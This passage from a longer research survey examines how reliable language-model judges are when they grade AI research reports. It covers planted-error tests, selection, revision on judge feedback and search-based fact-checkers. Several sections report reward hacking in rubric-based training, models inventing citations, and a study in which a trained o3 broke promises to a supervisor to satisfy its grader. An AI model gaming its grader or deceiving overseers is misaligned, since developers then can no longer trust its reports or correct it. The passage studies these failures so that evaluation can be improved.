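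Similarly, when an agent repeats an earlier search, the new step looks fine to a judge that sees only that step. In the REFLECT test, the judge also saw all earlier steps, which probably explains why it caught repeated searches more often when it scored one step at a time. A judge that scores one passage with the rest of the report as context may therefore have some of the advantages of both methods.

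### Picking the best of several versions

Developers often have an agent write several drafts and keep the one that the judge scores highest. *Time to REFLECT* imitated this by grouping each original with four to seven flawed versions. The judge succeeded only if the original scored higher than all of them:

S(original) > the highest S among the flawed versions

Accuracy was lower on groups than on single pairs, and it fell most on search records. Some of this drop occurs because the chance of picking the original at random falls as the group grows. A judge that scored at random and never tied would find the original in 50% of pairs, 20% of groups with four flawed versions and 12.5% of groups with seven. Ties lower accuracy further, because the judge fails if it gives even one flawed version the same score as the original. The drop therefore does not show that the judge reads less carefully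 when there are more candidates.

In the study's most accurate settings, which were expensive, the judge compared two versions directly and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The cost rises quickly if the judge compares every draft with every other one. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Noticing a flaw without marking it down

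Rounding and ties cannot explain the results of *Tampered ML* (2026). Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues planted one flaw in each of 1,858 proposals for machine-learning experiments. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of them. In one test, judges separately scored the original and flawed versions of 1,000 proposals from 0 to 100. They scored each version three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. A tie counted as half a success, so guessing would give 50%.

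Every judge did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored the two versions separately than when it saw them together. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, gave the sound version the higher average score 68.8% of the time. Rubrics written for each item did not eliminate the difference.

These figures somewhat understate the judges' ability. The researchers removed pairs that some models found easy, and their human check suggests that only about 86% of the planted flaws are valid. In many of the disputed cases, the reviewers thought the edited design was a legitimate alternative.

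Ebadian and colleagues read the judges' reasoning for wrong choices in the side-by-side test and found that judges often named the flaw but gave it too little weight. One judge accepted a design that leaked information about the correct answers because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others excused a flaw as common practice or repeated the proposal's justification for it.

On a set of difficult pairs, the judge did better when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A separate review of each design, with the problems sorted by severity, also helped, even without a warning that anything was wrong. The warning had no downside in this test because one design in every pair was flawed. With sound reports, the same warning could cause false alarms, as seems to have happened when Kumar and colleagues told judges to look for defects.

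### Counting faults instead of giving a mark

If a judge detects more faults than its score reflects, a developer can have it list the faults and calculate the score from the list. Wang and colleagues did this for two measures in LiveResearchBench. Their ICLR 2026 slides report that a simple score from 1 to 5 agreed with people less than 50% of the time. They then split the task into yes-or-no checklists, lists of errors, direct comparisons and checks of individual citations, and report agreement of 82% to 100%.

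The improvement is probably real, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Two people are more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question than on a mark from 1 to 5. For the checklists, an expert answered each question, read the verdicts of three models and chose which they preferred. The 98.3% agreement on presentation is the share of cases in which the expert preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. Taken separately, the two models scored 95% and 85%.

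The 82% agreement on contradictions covers 128 problems that the judges had flagged, so it shows that most of the flagged contradictions were genuine. Neither this figure nor the 85.9% agreement on missing citations measures how many problems the judges missed.

Counting errors keeps a single error from being diluted in a long report. In LiveResearchBench, the first contradiction lowers the consistency score from 100 to 90 whether the report makes 40 claims or 400. But a trivial contradiction lowers the score as much as a serious one, and longer reports have more chances to lose points.

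Reviewers of scientific papers already work from lists of faults. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and had AI systems write referee reports on them. Each copy contained up to four errors, ranging from misplaced decimal points to contradictions between the abstract and the body. A system got credit for each planted error its report identified, regardless of the report's overall verdict on the paper.

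With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A detailed 978-line prompt raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3% but left GPT-5.5 almost unchanged, at 61.3%. False alarms on clean copies stayed below 10% for most systems. Even GPT-5.5 found only about a fifth of the errors in how papers described the work they cited, which a reviewer often cannot detect without that work.

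A list of faults only helps if the final score depends on it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format for research that AI agents can check. It includes an automatic auditor that lists faults and marks six aspects of an argument from 1 to 5. The auditor flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but its mark for the affected aspect did not fall as the rubric required. The paper suggests calculating the verdict from the list of faults. For example, a developer could cap the score of any report with a critical fault, so that good prose elsewhere could not make up for it.

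### Planted and natural errors

These detection rates depend on what the researchers planted. *Time to REFLECT* prints examples of natural faults beside its planted ones, and for some types the natural faults are much larger. A real report on how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas became rich covered West Germany and Japan in detail but almost ignored the Americas. Its planted counterpart was the shortened passage about a financial model. Another real report, on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, broke down into strings of repeated words. Its planted counterpart was "admit" in place of "admits". A judge that missed the planted faults might easily catch the natural ones.

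Planted errors are much more like natural ones when the error is an invented fact. One agent confused two similarly named molecules in a report on fruit flies, the same kind of mistake as writing "selenite" for "selenate". The low scores on planted falsehoods are therefore a better guide to real reports than the scores on language or coverage. However, there are few natural examples, and those for search records all come from one question.

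Some planted errors are easier to spot than real ones because the edit reads badly. *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), tests AI reviewers on 1,164 contradictions that a language model inserted into conference papers. People who checked 50 of them thought 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer could notice the awkward edit without understanding the contradiction.

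Teo and colleagues also mapped how the claims in each paper depend on one another. The reviewers caught a contradiction less often the further it was from the paper's main claims. Readers would partly want this, since errors in minor details usually matter less. But it also means that a test with most of its errors in the main claims will give higher detection rates than one that spreads them evenly.

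All the review systems did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions. The real mistakes came from papers their authors had withdrawn, so somebody had already found them. Errors that nobody has noticed are probably even harder to detect, and no test of this kind can include them.

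## What happens when systems act on a judge's verdicts

Developers often connect a judge's verdicts to the system that wrote the text, so the judge's mistakes can change what the system produces. An agent may revise its report to address the judge's comments, or a program may keep whichever of several drafts scored highest. Developers can also use the scores as the reward in training, which makes the agent more likely to write whatever scored well. A mistake has none of these effects if a person only reads the verdict.

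### How selection keeps the errors a judge misses

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports on the Eskmouth bridge. Forty are sound, 30 contradict themselves about the bridge's length, and 30 give the old £2 toll. The judge catches most of the contradictions but cannot check the toll, so it approves 76 reports: the 40 sound ones, 6 contradictory ones and all 30 with the old toll. The developer trains the agent on those 76 reports, the agent's next reports have exactly the same mix, and the developer repeats the process.

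| Reports | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 53% | 56% |
| Contradictory length | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Old toll | 30% | 39% | 42% |

The reports improve overall, but the old toll becomes more common because reports that contain it replace some of the rejected ones. The old toll accounts for half of the faulty reports at the start and 96% after two rounds. By then, the judge would approve 99% of the reports, although 44% are faulty.

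The outcome is worse if the judge also rejects correct claims. A judge that relies on the old £2 toll might reject half of the reports it would otherwise approve, because they give the current £3.50. The share of reports with the old toll would then rise to 57% after one round and 74% after two, while the share of sound reports would fall to 25%.

Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. Suppose the agent writes eight drafts in the original proportions, and the judge always marks down a contradiction but scores the other drafts equally. The winner then has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contradicting itself, but a 43% chance of giving the old toll, compared with 30% for a single draft. Real judges also miss visible faults. In *Time to REFLECT*, they often failed to score an unflawed original above all its flawed versions.

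In training, a judge's blind spot matters only if the agent makes the error in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = share of answers with the flaw × share of those answers that the judge accepts

For the reports above, exposure is 0.30 for the old toll and 0.06 for the contradictions. In the 12 main training runs in which a model learned to exploit its judge, the flaw with the highest exposure always came first, while the flaw that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six.

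Those runs used small models, maths problems and crude tricks, such as answering with a single bracket. The researchers had to teach the model these tricks beforehand because it almost never produced them on its own. Research agents already make outdated claims without being taught to, so they may meet the conditions for exploiting a judge more easily.

### Revising on a judge's comments

An agent that correctly gives the toll as £3.50 might change it to £2 if a judge objects. Kumar and colleagues compared judges with and without the source. They also tested whether comments from a judge that lacks the necessary material make answers worse.

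The main test used 1,080 short responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, commented on each response, the small model that wrote it revised it, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the new versions met. The judge was given only the response in one condition, and the instruction as well in another. For comparison, the small models also revised without comments, or with a correct list of the requirements they had missed.

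The team repeated the test on factual questions and arithmetic problems, using the answer key to tell the model only that its answer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct.

| | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
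| True list of defects | 90 | 81 | 91 |

When models revised using comments from the judge that lacked the material, they fixed 90 unmet requirements in the instructions but broke 331 that they had already met. Models that received no comments fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other changes.

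The share of requirements met fell with each round of revision, and most of the drop came in the first. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three. Models told only to revise ended at 90%.

A static judge of research reports normally sees the question and lacks only the sources, so a judge that never sees the instruction is an extreme case. Kumar and colleagues therefore also showed the judge the user's request with the requirements removed. Its comments still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. In the question-answering test, the judge saw the question but not the background text, and accuracy fell by about 4 points. Accuracy fell by 3 points when the model revised without comments, so the comments may have added little harm.

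On arithmetic, telling the model to revise without giving it feedback made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong, more than any other option. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model with no new information changes right answers because the instruction implies that something is wrong. The comparison also favours the judges, because their solutions were revised only when the judge found a fault, whereas the bare instruction applied to every solution.

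Giving the judge the right material did not guarantee useful comments. Even with the material, Gemini's comments did little better than the bare instruction on the first two tasks, and the arithmetic score ended slightly below where it started. Claude Haiku 4.5's comments raised the three scores by 7, 16 and 6 points when it had the material, and lowered them by 9, 7 and 4 points when it did not.

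When the models addressed only the most severe complaint from the judge that lacked the material, the loss on the instructions shrank from 10 points to 4. A stronger agent might also reduce the loss by rejecting wrong comments, especially if it still has its sources, but these experiments used only models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and did not include long reports.

### Training on rubric scores

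The model that Zhou trained to win a judge's approval got more approval without becoming more accurate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens when the reward comes from a rubric, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with one judge marking each rubric item as met or not. At regular intervals, three stronger judges checked the items that the training judge had newly marked as met. The researchers counted a mark as false if all three stronger judges rejected it.

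With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The rise may overstate how much the model learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini, because as real improvement slows, more of the new credits will come from the judge's random mistakes. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off, and the model later lost a quarter of its gain on a separate medical benchmark. Both results also point to exploitation.

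The judge's false credits fell into three groups of similar size: answers that met only part of an item, answers that implied something without stating it, and answers that covered the right topic but not the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

Using a stronger judge in training did not help with faults that the rubric left out. Judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. These verdicts also came from language models, so the factual decline is less certain than if the answers had been checked against sources. Still, rubrics for research reports similarly emphasize coverage, so training on them could plausibly have the same effect.

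### Which way a citation judge errs

A citation judge that accepts unsupported claims rewards an agent for writing them. If it rejects sound citations instead, the agent may learn to cite less or to hedge more. Leung and colleagues argue that developers need to measure both kinds of error before they use a judge as a reward, because a single F1 score hides the difference:

F1 = 2 × good accepted / (2 × good accepted + bad accepted + good rejected)

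A judge's F1 score falls both when it accepts citations that do not support their claims and when it rejects citations that do, so the score alone does not show which error the judge makes more often. In the team's test report, 115 citations supported their claims and 509 did not. Counts calculated from the published rates show that two of the eight judges made opposite mistakes despite similar F1 scores for factual support.

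| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 of 115 | 71 of 509 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 of 115 | 12 of 509 |

These two judges rejected the smallest and largest shares of good citations, 18% and 47%. The highest F1 for support was 0.750. When the judges assessed only whether a source was relevant, F1 ranged from 0.700 to 0.908. Every judge was too strict on relevance, passing between 43% and 72% of the citations when 79% deserved to pass.

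Leung and colleagues conclude that the main fault in judging support is rejecting good citations. This probably holds for ordinary reports. In a report with 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, the error rates from the test would lead GPT-5.4-mini to reject about 15 good citations and accept 3 bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 38 good ones and accept at most one bad one. In the test itself, GPT-5.4-mini accepted more bad citations than it rejected good ones, but only because the test report had more than four bad citations for every good one.

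The team tested a single report and did not train an agent, so the effect of a strict judge on how agents cite sources is still a prediction. Even a perfectly calibrated judge of whether sources support claims would fully reward an agent for citing the newspaper that misprinted the Eskmouth bridge's opening year.

### Does training produce invented citations?

A reward that counts citations without checking them could teach a model to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in a pre-registered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before any model answered a question.

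The 900 questions covered US case law, science and medicine. Well-known sources existed for a third of them, only obscure sources for another third, and none for the rest. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 open-weight models from three families. Each family included a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release.

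On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. The rise was about as steep on questions with well-known sources, and adding three more models did not change that result. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on questions with obscure sources, reasoning that models are most likely to invent a source when a real one exists but is hard to recall.

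The timing also gives little reason to think that rewards caused the rise. Most of it appeared after the models learned to imitate examples but before they were trained on preferences or rewards. Base models rarely cited anything, so they had few chances to invent a source.

Better instruction-following could explain much of the pattern. In the trained models, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It rose only to about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. A model that follows such a request for citations but cannot look anything up will invent sources, even if training never rewarded invented ones.

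Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A reward that counts sources would therefore favour models that invent more of them, but the study does not show that developers' rewards work this way.

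The automatic checker behind these rates at first only looked citations up in databases, and it matched human labels on 46% of a sample of 50. Adding a language-model judge with web search raised the match to 96%, but calling every citation real would have matched 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combined checker was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

The judge's standard also shifted during the study. The share of citations it called invented rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, though the mix of citations hardly changed. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels, which makes the exact rates less certain. But about 80% of the judge's "invented" verdicts were correct in the harder sample, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5% to 57%.

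### Models that side with their grader

The agent in the Eskmouth example doesn't need to know that a judge exists, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A capable model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves like one trying to satisfy the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

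The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with those roles reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

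The test compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend across 14 tests. The late version sided with the grader more often than the early one did, but its choices between users and developers changed much less, so it is unlikely that it had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

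The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and depends on beliefs the researchers implanted in the model. It shows that a model trained on scores can act on what it thinks its grader wants, even against what it believes its developer wants. It does not show that research agents do this when they write long reports, or that a report judge's scores would produce the same tendency.

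If a research agent did become a reward-seeker, even errors it rarely makes by accident could become a problem. An agent that believed its judge never opened the cited pages could stop checking them. Researchers could test for this by giving two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about whether the judge opens the cited pages, then comparing how many unsupported claims each makes.

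## Judges that can search and check

If judges miss false and outdated claims because they cannot search, one remedy is to let them search. Ben Avraham and colleagues propose "capability parity", meaning that the judge should have roughly the same abilities as the agent it grades, so that it can find evidence, check claims against it and reason about the results.

The argument for search is strongest for facts the judge never learned, such as the rise in the Eskmouth toll, and weaker for faulty reasoning, which is often visible in the report itself. Judges without search also did well in several experiments when researchers gave them the correct answers, so search isn't the only way to supply missing information. A judge with search can also repeat the agent's mistakes. If both use the same search engine, both may find the council's 2021 page and stop there.

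### How DREAM grades a report

Ben Avraham and colleagues built DREAM on this principle, and it works in two phases. In the first, it decides what to check before it sees any report. An agent researches the question, using tools that can search the web, research papers and code. It then writes a yes-or-no checklist of current facts, and harder questions about the reasoning, each with its checking plan. These are the two sets of questions used in the experiments on outdated and badly argued reports.

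In the second phase, DREAM sends each measure to the simplest judge that can handle it:

| Measure | What it covers | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Clarity, organisation and flow | Language model without tools |
| Key-information coverage | The agent's yes-or-no questions | Language model without tools |
| Reasoning quality | The agent's checking plans | Agent with search |
| Factuality | Whether the main claims are true | Fixed steps, with web search |
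| Citation integrity | Whether claims have citations that support them | Fixed steps that open the cited pages |
| Domain authoritativeness | The reputation of the cited websites | Fixed steps, with a language model's rating |

The coverage judge doesn't need to search, because the agent has already put the current facts into the questions.

The factuality check works like this:

1. A language model extracts the 30 claims that matter most to the question.
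2. It writes neutral search queries for each one. "Current Eskmouth bridge toll" is better than "Eskmouth bridge toll £2", which would mostly find pages that repeat the old figure.
3. It goes through the results twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
4. It labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The score leaves out the unverifiable claims:

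factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

This makes the score easy to misread. Suppose 12 of the 30 claims are supported, 3 are contradicted and 15 are unverifiable. The report scores 12/15, or 80%, even if all 15 unverifiable claims are false. False claims about obscure subjects are especially likely to be marked unverifiable, because few pages discuss them.

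Besides running the planted-error experiments, the team had expert and non-expert annotators rate the questions the agent writes. One rating was for verifiability, meaning whether someone could confirm the answer objectively from available evidence or clear logic. The table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who wrote the questions | Coverage questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
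| Language model, in one step | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Agent without search | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Agent with search | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Search accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the coverage questions but less than half of it on the reasoning questions, where working in several steps helped slightly more than search did.

A high rating doesn't guarantee that the expected answer is true. If the agent had found only the 2021 page, it might have asked "Does the report state that the toll is £2?" An annotator could reasonably call that question relevant, clear and easy to verify, but DREAM would mark down every report that gave the right toll.

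Ben Avraham and colleagues also ran the second phase with three different underlying models. All three ranked the same three research agents in the same order on every measure except writing quality. The scores varied more than the "minor fluctuations" the team described. One agent's score for the reputation of its cited websites was 9 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 with Kimi K2.5 and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2.

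The DREAM paper acknowledges that DREAM is slower and more expensive than a static judge, and its verdicts depend on outside services and whatever the search engine returns. DREAM also grades only the finished report, so its scores don't show whether the agent searched well or was lucky.

### Checking claims that have no citation

A report might cite the traffic survey when it first mentions the fall in traffic at Eskmouth, then repeat the claim in its conclusion without a citation. Most citation checks would skip the repeated claim. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that traces such claims back to their sources.

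DEER sorts claims into six types and checks three of them: claims with their own citation, claims whose source appears elsewhere in the same section, and claims whose source appears in an earlier section. For an uncited claim, a language model picks out the earlier sentences it depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. DEER doesn't check whether the other three types are true: summaries of the report's own content, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. An invented figure with no source would therefore go unchecked, though it would lower the report's score for evidence coverage.

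Tracing works moderately well. On 131 uncited claims, the overlap between the sources the model recovered and the correct ones was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. This test included only claims that the model had sorted into the right type. The model often sorted claims incorrectly, so the whole process is less accurate.

DEER checks claims against the report's own sources and does not search for others, so the £2 toll would still pass. Its checker also seems too strict. Two people labelled 100 claims, with good agreement (kappa of 0.80), and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. In the low-cost setting that Han and colleagues chose, the checker was right 77.0% of the time, which corresponds to 67 of those 87 claims. Approving all 87 would have been right 94% of the time. At most 5 of the checker's 20 mistakes could have been approvals of unsupported claims, so it must have rejected at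 least 15 supported ones. It was right 88.5% of the time on claims that the team had made false by negating them or changing a number.

A separate judge grades each report's quality on 101 rubric items, without searching. For each of the 50 tasks, an expert wrote notes on what a good report must cover, and a second expert reviewed them. To test this judge, Han and colleagues had two specialists rate each of 45 reports. The table shows how closely the judge's scores matched the specialists', averaged over five models.

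| What the judge received | Correlation | Same preference between two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall score | 0.64 | 66% |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.67 | 80% |
| Detailed rubric | 0.62 | 78% |
| Detailed rubric and expert notes | 0.75 | 84% |
| Two specialists compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% |

The notes helped more than the detailed rubric did, so someone who knows the subject can make up for some of what a static judge lacks. But the 84% does not show that the judge is better than a specialist, because the team compared the judge with the average of two specialists' ratings, which varies less than one person's rating. The team also calculated each correlation from only three reports on the same task, then averaged the results over 15 tasks.

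### When the experts are wrong

Testing a fact-checking judge requires claims with known labels, which researchers usually get from experts. But in *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found that specialists judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly, even though the conditions favoured them. Each specialist had published a peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. They had proposed the research questions and chosen the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they judged were hidden tests, and they knew that such tests were included and that their full pay depended on passing them.

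The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of those claims, 120 were deliberately false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have approved at least 33 false claims, even though the subjects were in their own fields.

Huang and colleagues concluded that labels should stay open to revision. In their procedure, Audit-then-Score, an automatic checker judges every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it proposes a new label with evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasoning already on file and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger. The researchers then score the checker against the updated labels.

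Specialists served as auditors in three rounds, with a stronger checker each time. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. The later rounds were also quicker because the number of claims needing expert attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

### Can a persuasive checker spoil a correct label?

The main protection against a persuasive but wrong checker is the auditor's judgement, which sometimes fails. The table shows what happened to the hidden claims after an audit. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and their totals match those in the first round.

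| Expert's first label | Checker's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

When the checker wrongly disagreed with 23 correct labels, the expert changed 4 of them to match it. The audit was still worthwhile, because it corrected 32 other labels. However, the procedure reopens a claim only when the checker disagrees with its label, so the 16 claims that the checker and the label both had wrong stayed wrong.

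The researchers tried requiring a second auditor, an AI agent, to agree before any label changed. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, because the rule blocked good corrections as well as bad ones. They also keep every version of the labels so that a later checker can challenge a bad change. They plan to have experts review the benchmark again whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

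Because 120 of the hidden claims are false and only 23 are true, they would much sooner expose a checker that led auditors to approve false claims than one that led them to reject true ones. A checker's score also benefits when it persuades auditors, because the score depends on labels the checker has just helped to change. That would be a serious problem if developers trained checkers to get their revisions accepted.

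DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, asks follow-up questions about each one, and repeats until it has enough evidence or reaches its limit. Using GPT-4.1, it agreed with the benchmark's labels on 83.4% of claims. SAFE, an older checker that judges claims from short search excerpts, agreed on 55.9%, and GPT-Researcher, a research agent the team repurposed as a checker, agreed on 69.1%. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because it had helped to revise those labels in two of the three rounds, though its lead is probably too large for this to be the whole explanation.

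The two other checkers made opposite errors. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims, often because it found no excerpt that confirmed them. GPT-Researcher accepted 99% of the supported claims but also about 78% of the unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.60 for both and 0.82 for DeepFact-Eval. Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised its cost by half without improving its accuracy.

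Careful checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs about $116 for a report with 100 claims, while DEER costs 50 cents to a dollar for a whole report. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces DeepFact-Eval's cost to $21 but also lowers its accuracy to 76.3%.

### Thirteen models asked whether references are real

A judge that can search may not use search well. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 100 references from published computer science papers, one at a time, and asked whether each matched a real publication. Half of the references were valid, and the rest had wrong details or pointed to papers that nobody could find. With search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models were right only 38% of the time on average. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

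Guessing would give about 50%, so these scores are too low to result from ignorance alone. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised its score to 73%. The choice of references may explain this. The wider collection includes an invalid reference that gives a real paper's authors and conference but a very different title. A model that found the paper might well call the reference valid. The valid references would also look unusually suspicious if they were mostly ones that software had failed to match and people had then found by hand.

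It is also unclear how much the models searched. The researchers used a third-party service and warn that its search setting may not provide each company's full search system. When they asked the same models to produce references, the average share of invalid ones was 55% with search and reasoning turned on and 53% with them off. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about current judges with full search tools. But it does show that a developer should check that a judge has opened a source before trusting its verdict.

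Xu and colleagues got better results from CiteVerifier, a fixed program that looks up each reference in academic databases and then on the web, and compares titles. People checked samples of its verdicts on references generated by language models, and agreed with all 400 "valid" verdicts and 392 of 400 "invalid" ones.

The program's flags were much less reliable on published papers. Of the 2,530 references it flagged there, people found that only 739 (29%) were invalid. This is mostly because invalid references are much rarer in published papers. About half of the generated references were invalid, while the program found only about one confirmed case per 3,000 references in published papers.

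### Where a fact-checker goes wrong

When a tool-using judge gives a wrong verdict, you can't tell from the verdict alone whether the search or the judgement failed. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by recording which passages reached the judge. They tested a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on 293 short claims from three datasets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about facts in Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims.

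The researchers first made searching easy by using small collections that contained only the evidence human annotators had chosen. A single search delivered all of that evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong:

| What happened | Claims |
|---|---|
| The search did not find all the evidence | 0 |
| The search found it, but the system dropped part of it before judging | 2 |
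| The system failed to return a usable verdict | 4 |
| The judge had all the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 |

In 33 of those 56 cases, the evidence settled the claim but the final verdict was "not enough information". The judge left the claim undecided in 15 of them. In the other 18, it reached a decision, but a program that checks verdicts against a set of rules withdrew it.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge read a passage that contradicts this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule requires extra checks when a claim reports what somebody said. It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

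The rules withdrew 24 verdicts, including some on claims that the evidence could not settle. Ten of the withdrawn verdicts had been correct, and only five withdrawals turned a wrong answer into a right one. Changing the model would not necessarily solve the problem, because when ten models judged identical evidence, eight sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages.

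The team then repeated the test with all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. They compared a single search with an agent that chose its own searches and decided when to stop. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Search method and collection | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, small collections | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Single search, full collections | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
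| The same search, run again | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Agent, full collections | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the accuracy drop came from the 65 claims that annotators had said the evidence could not settle. The judge correctly declined to decide on 49 of them with the small collections but only 14 with the full one. It got 101 of the other 128 claims, which did have evidence, right with either collection. Given pages on the right subject, the judge usually reached a verdict even when those pages did not justify one. A few of these verdicts may be right, since annotators can miss evidence in an encyclopedia that large.

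Retrieval was a more serious problem on the real-world claims. The archive held all the cited pages for only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, and a single search gave the judge all of those pages for only 6. Claims in research reports are more like these real-world claims, so better search may help more with reports than the Wikipedia results suggest.

The agent made about 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search, and any improvement was no larger than the variation between two identical runs. It was poor at deciding when to stop. With the small collections, about half of its investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an earlier action. On 31 of the 100 real-world claims, it stopped while it still listed a question as unanswered. With the full Wikipedia, it found complete evidence for 98 claims but passed it to the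 judge for only 85, while the single search delivered complete evidence for 109.

Pavlíček and colleagues used one small model for the search comparison, and a stronger agent might benefit more from extra searches. They had already used the 293 claims while developing the system, but their agent still showed no clear advantage on 714 Wikipedia claims they had not used before.

### One claim, step by step

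Suppose a tool-using judge has to check the claim that the Eskmouth toll is £2. The council's page from 2021 confirms it, while the minutes of a meeting in 2025 record the rise to £3.50. The judge can go wrong at any of these steps:

| Step | How the error could slip through |
|---|---|
| Choosing claims | The toll is not among the 30 claims selected for checking |
| Writing queries | The query includes "£2" and finds pages that repeat it |
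| Retrieval | The search engine has not indexed the minutes |
| Stopping | The judge finds the 2021 page and looks no further |
| Selecting evidence | The system finds the minutes but leaves them out of the final prompt |
| Judgement | The judge reads the minutes and takes the rise for a proposal |
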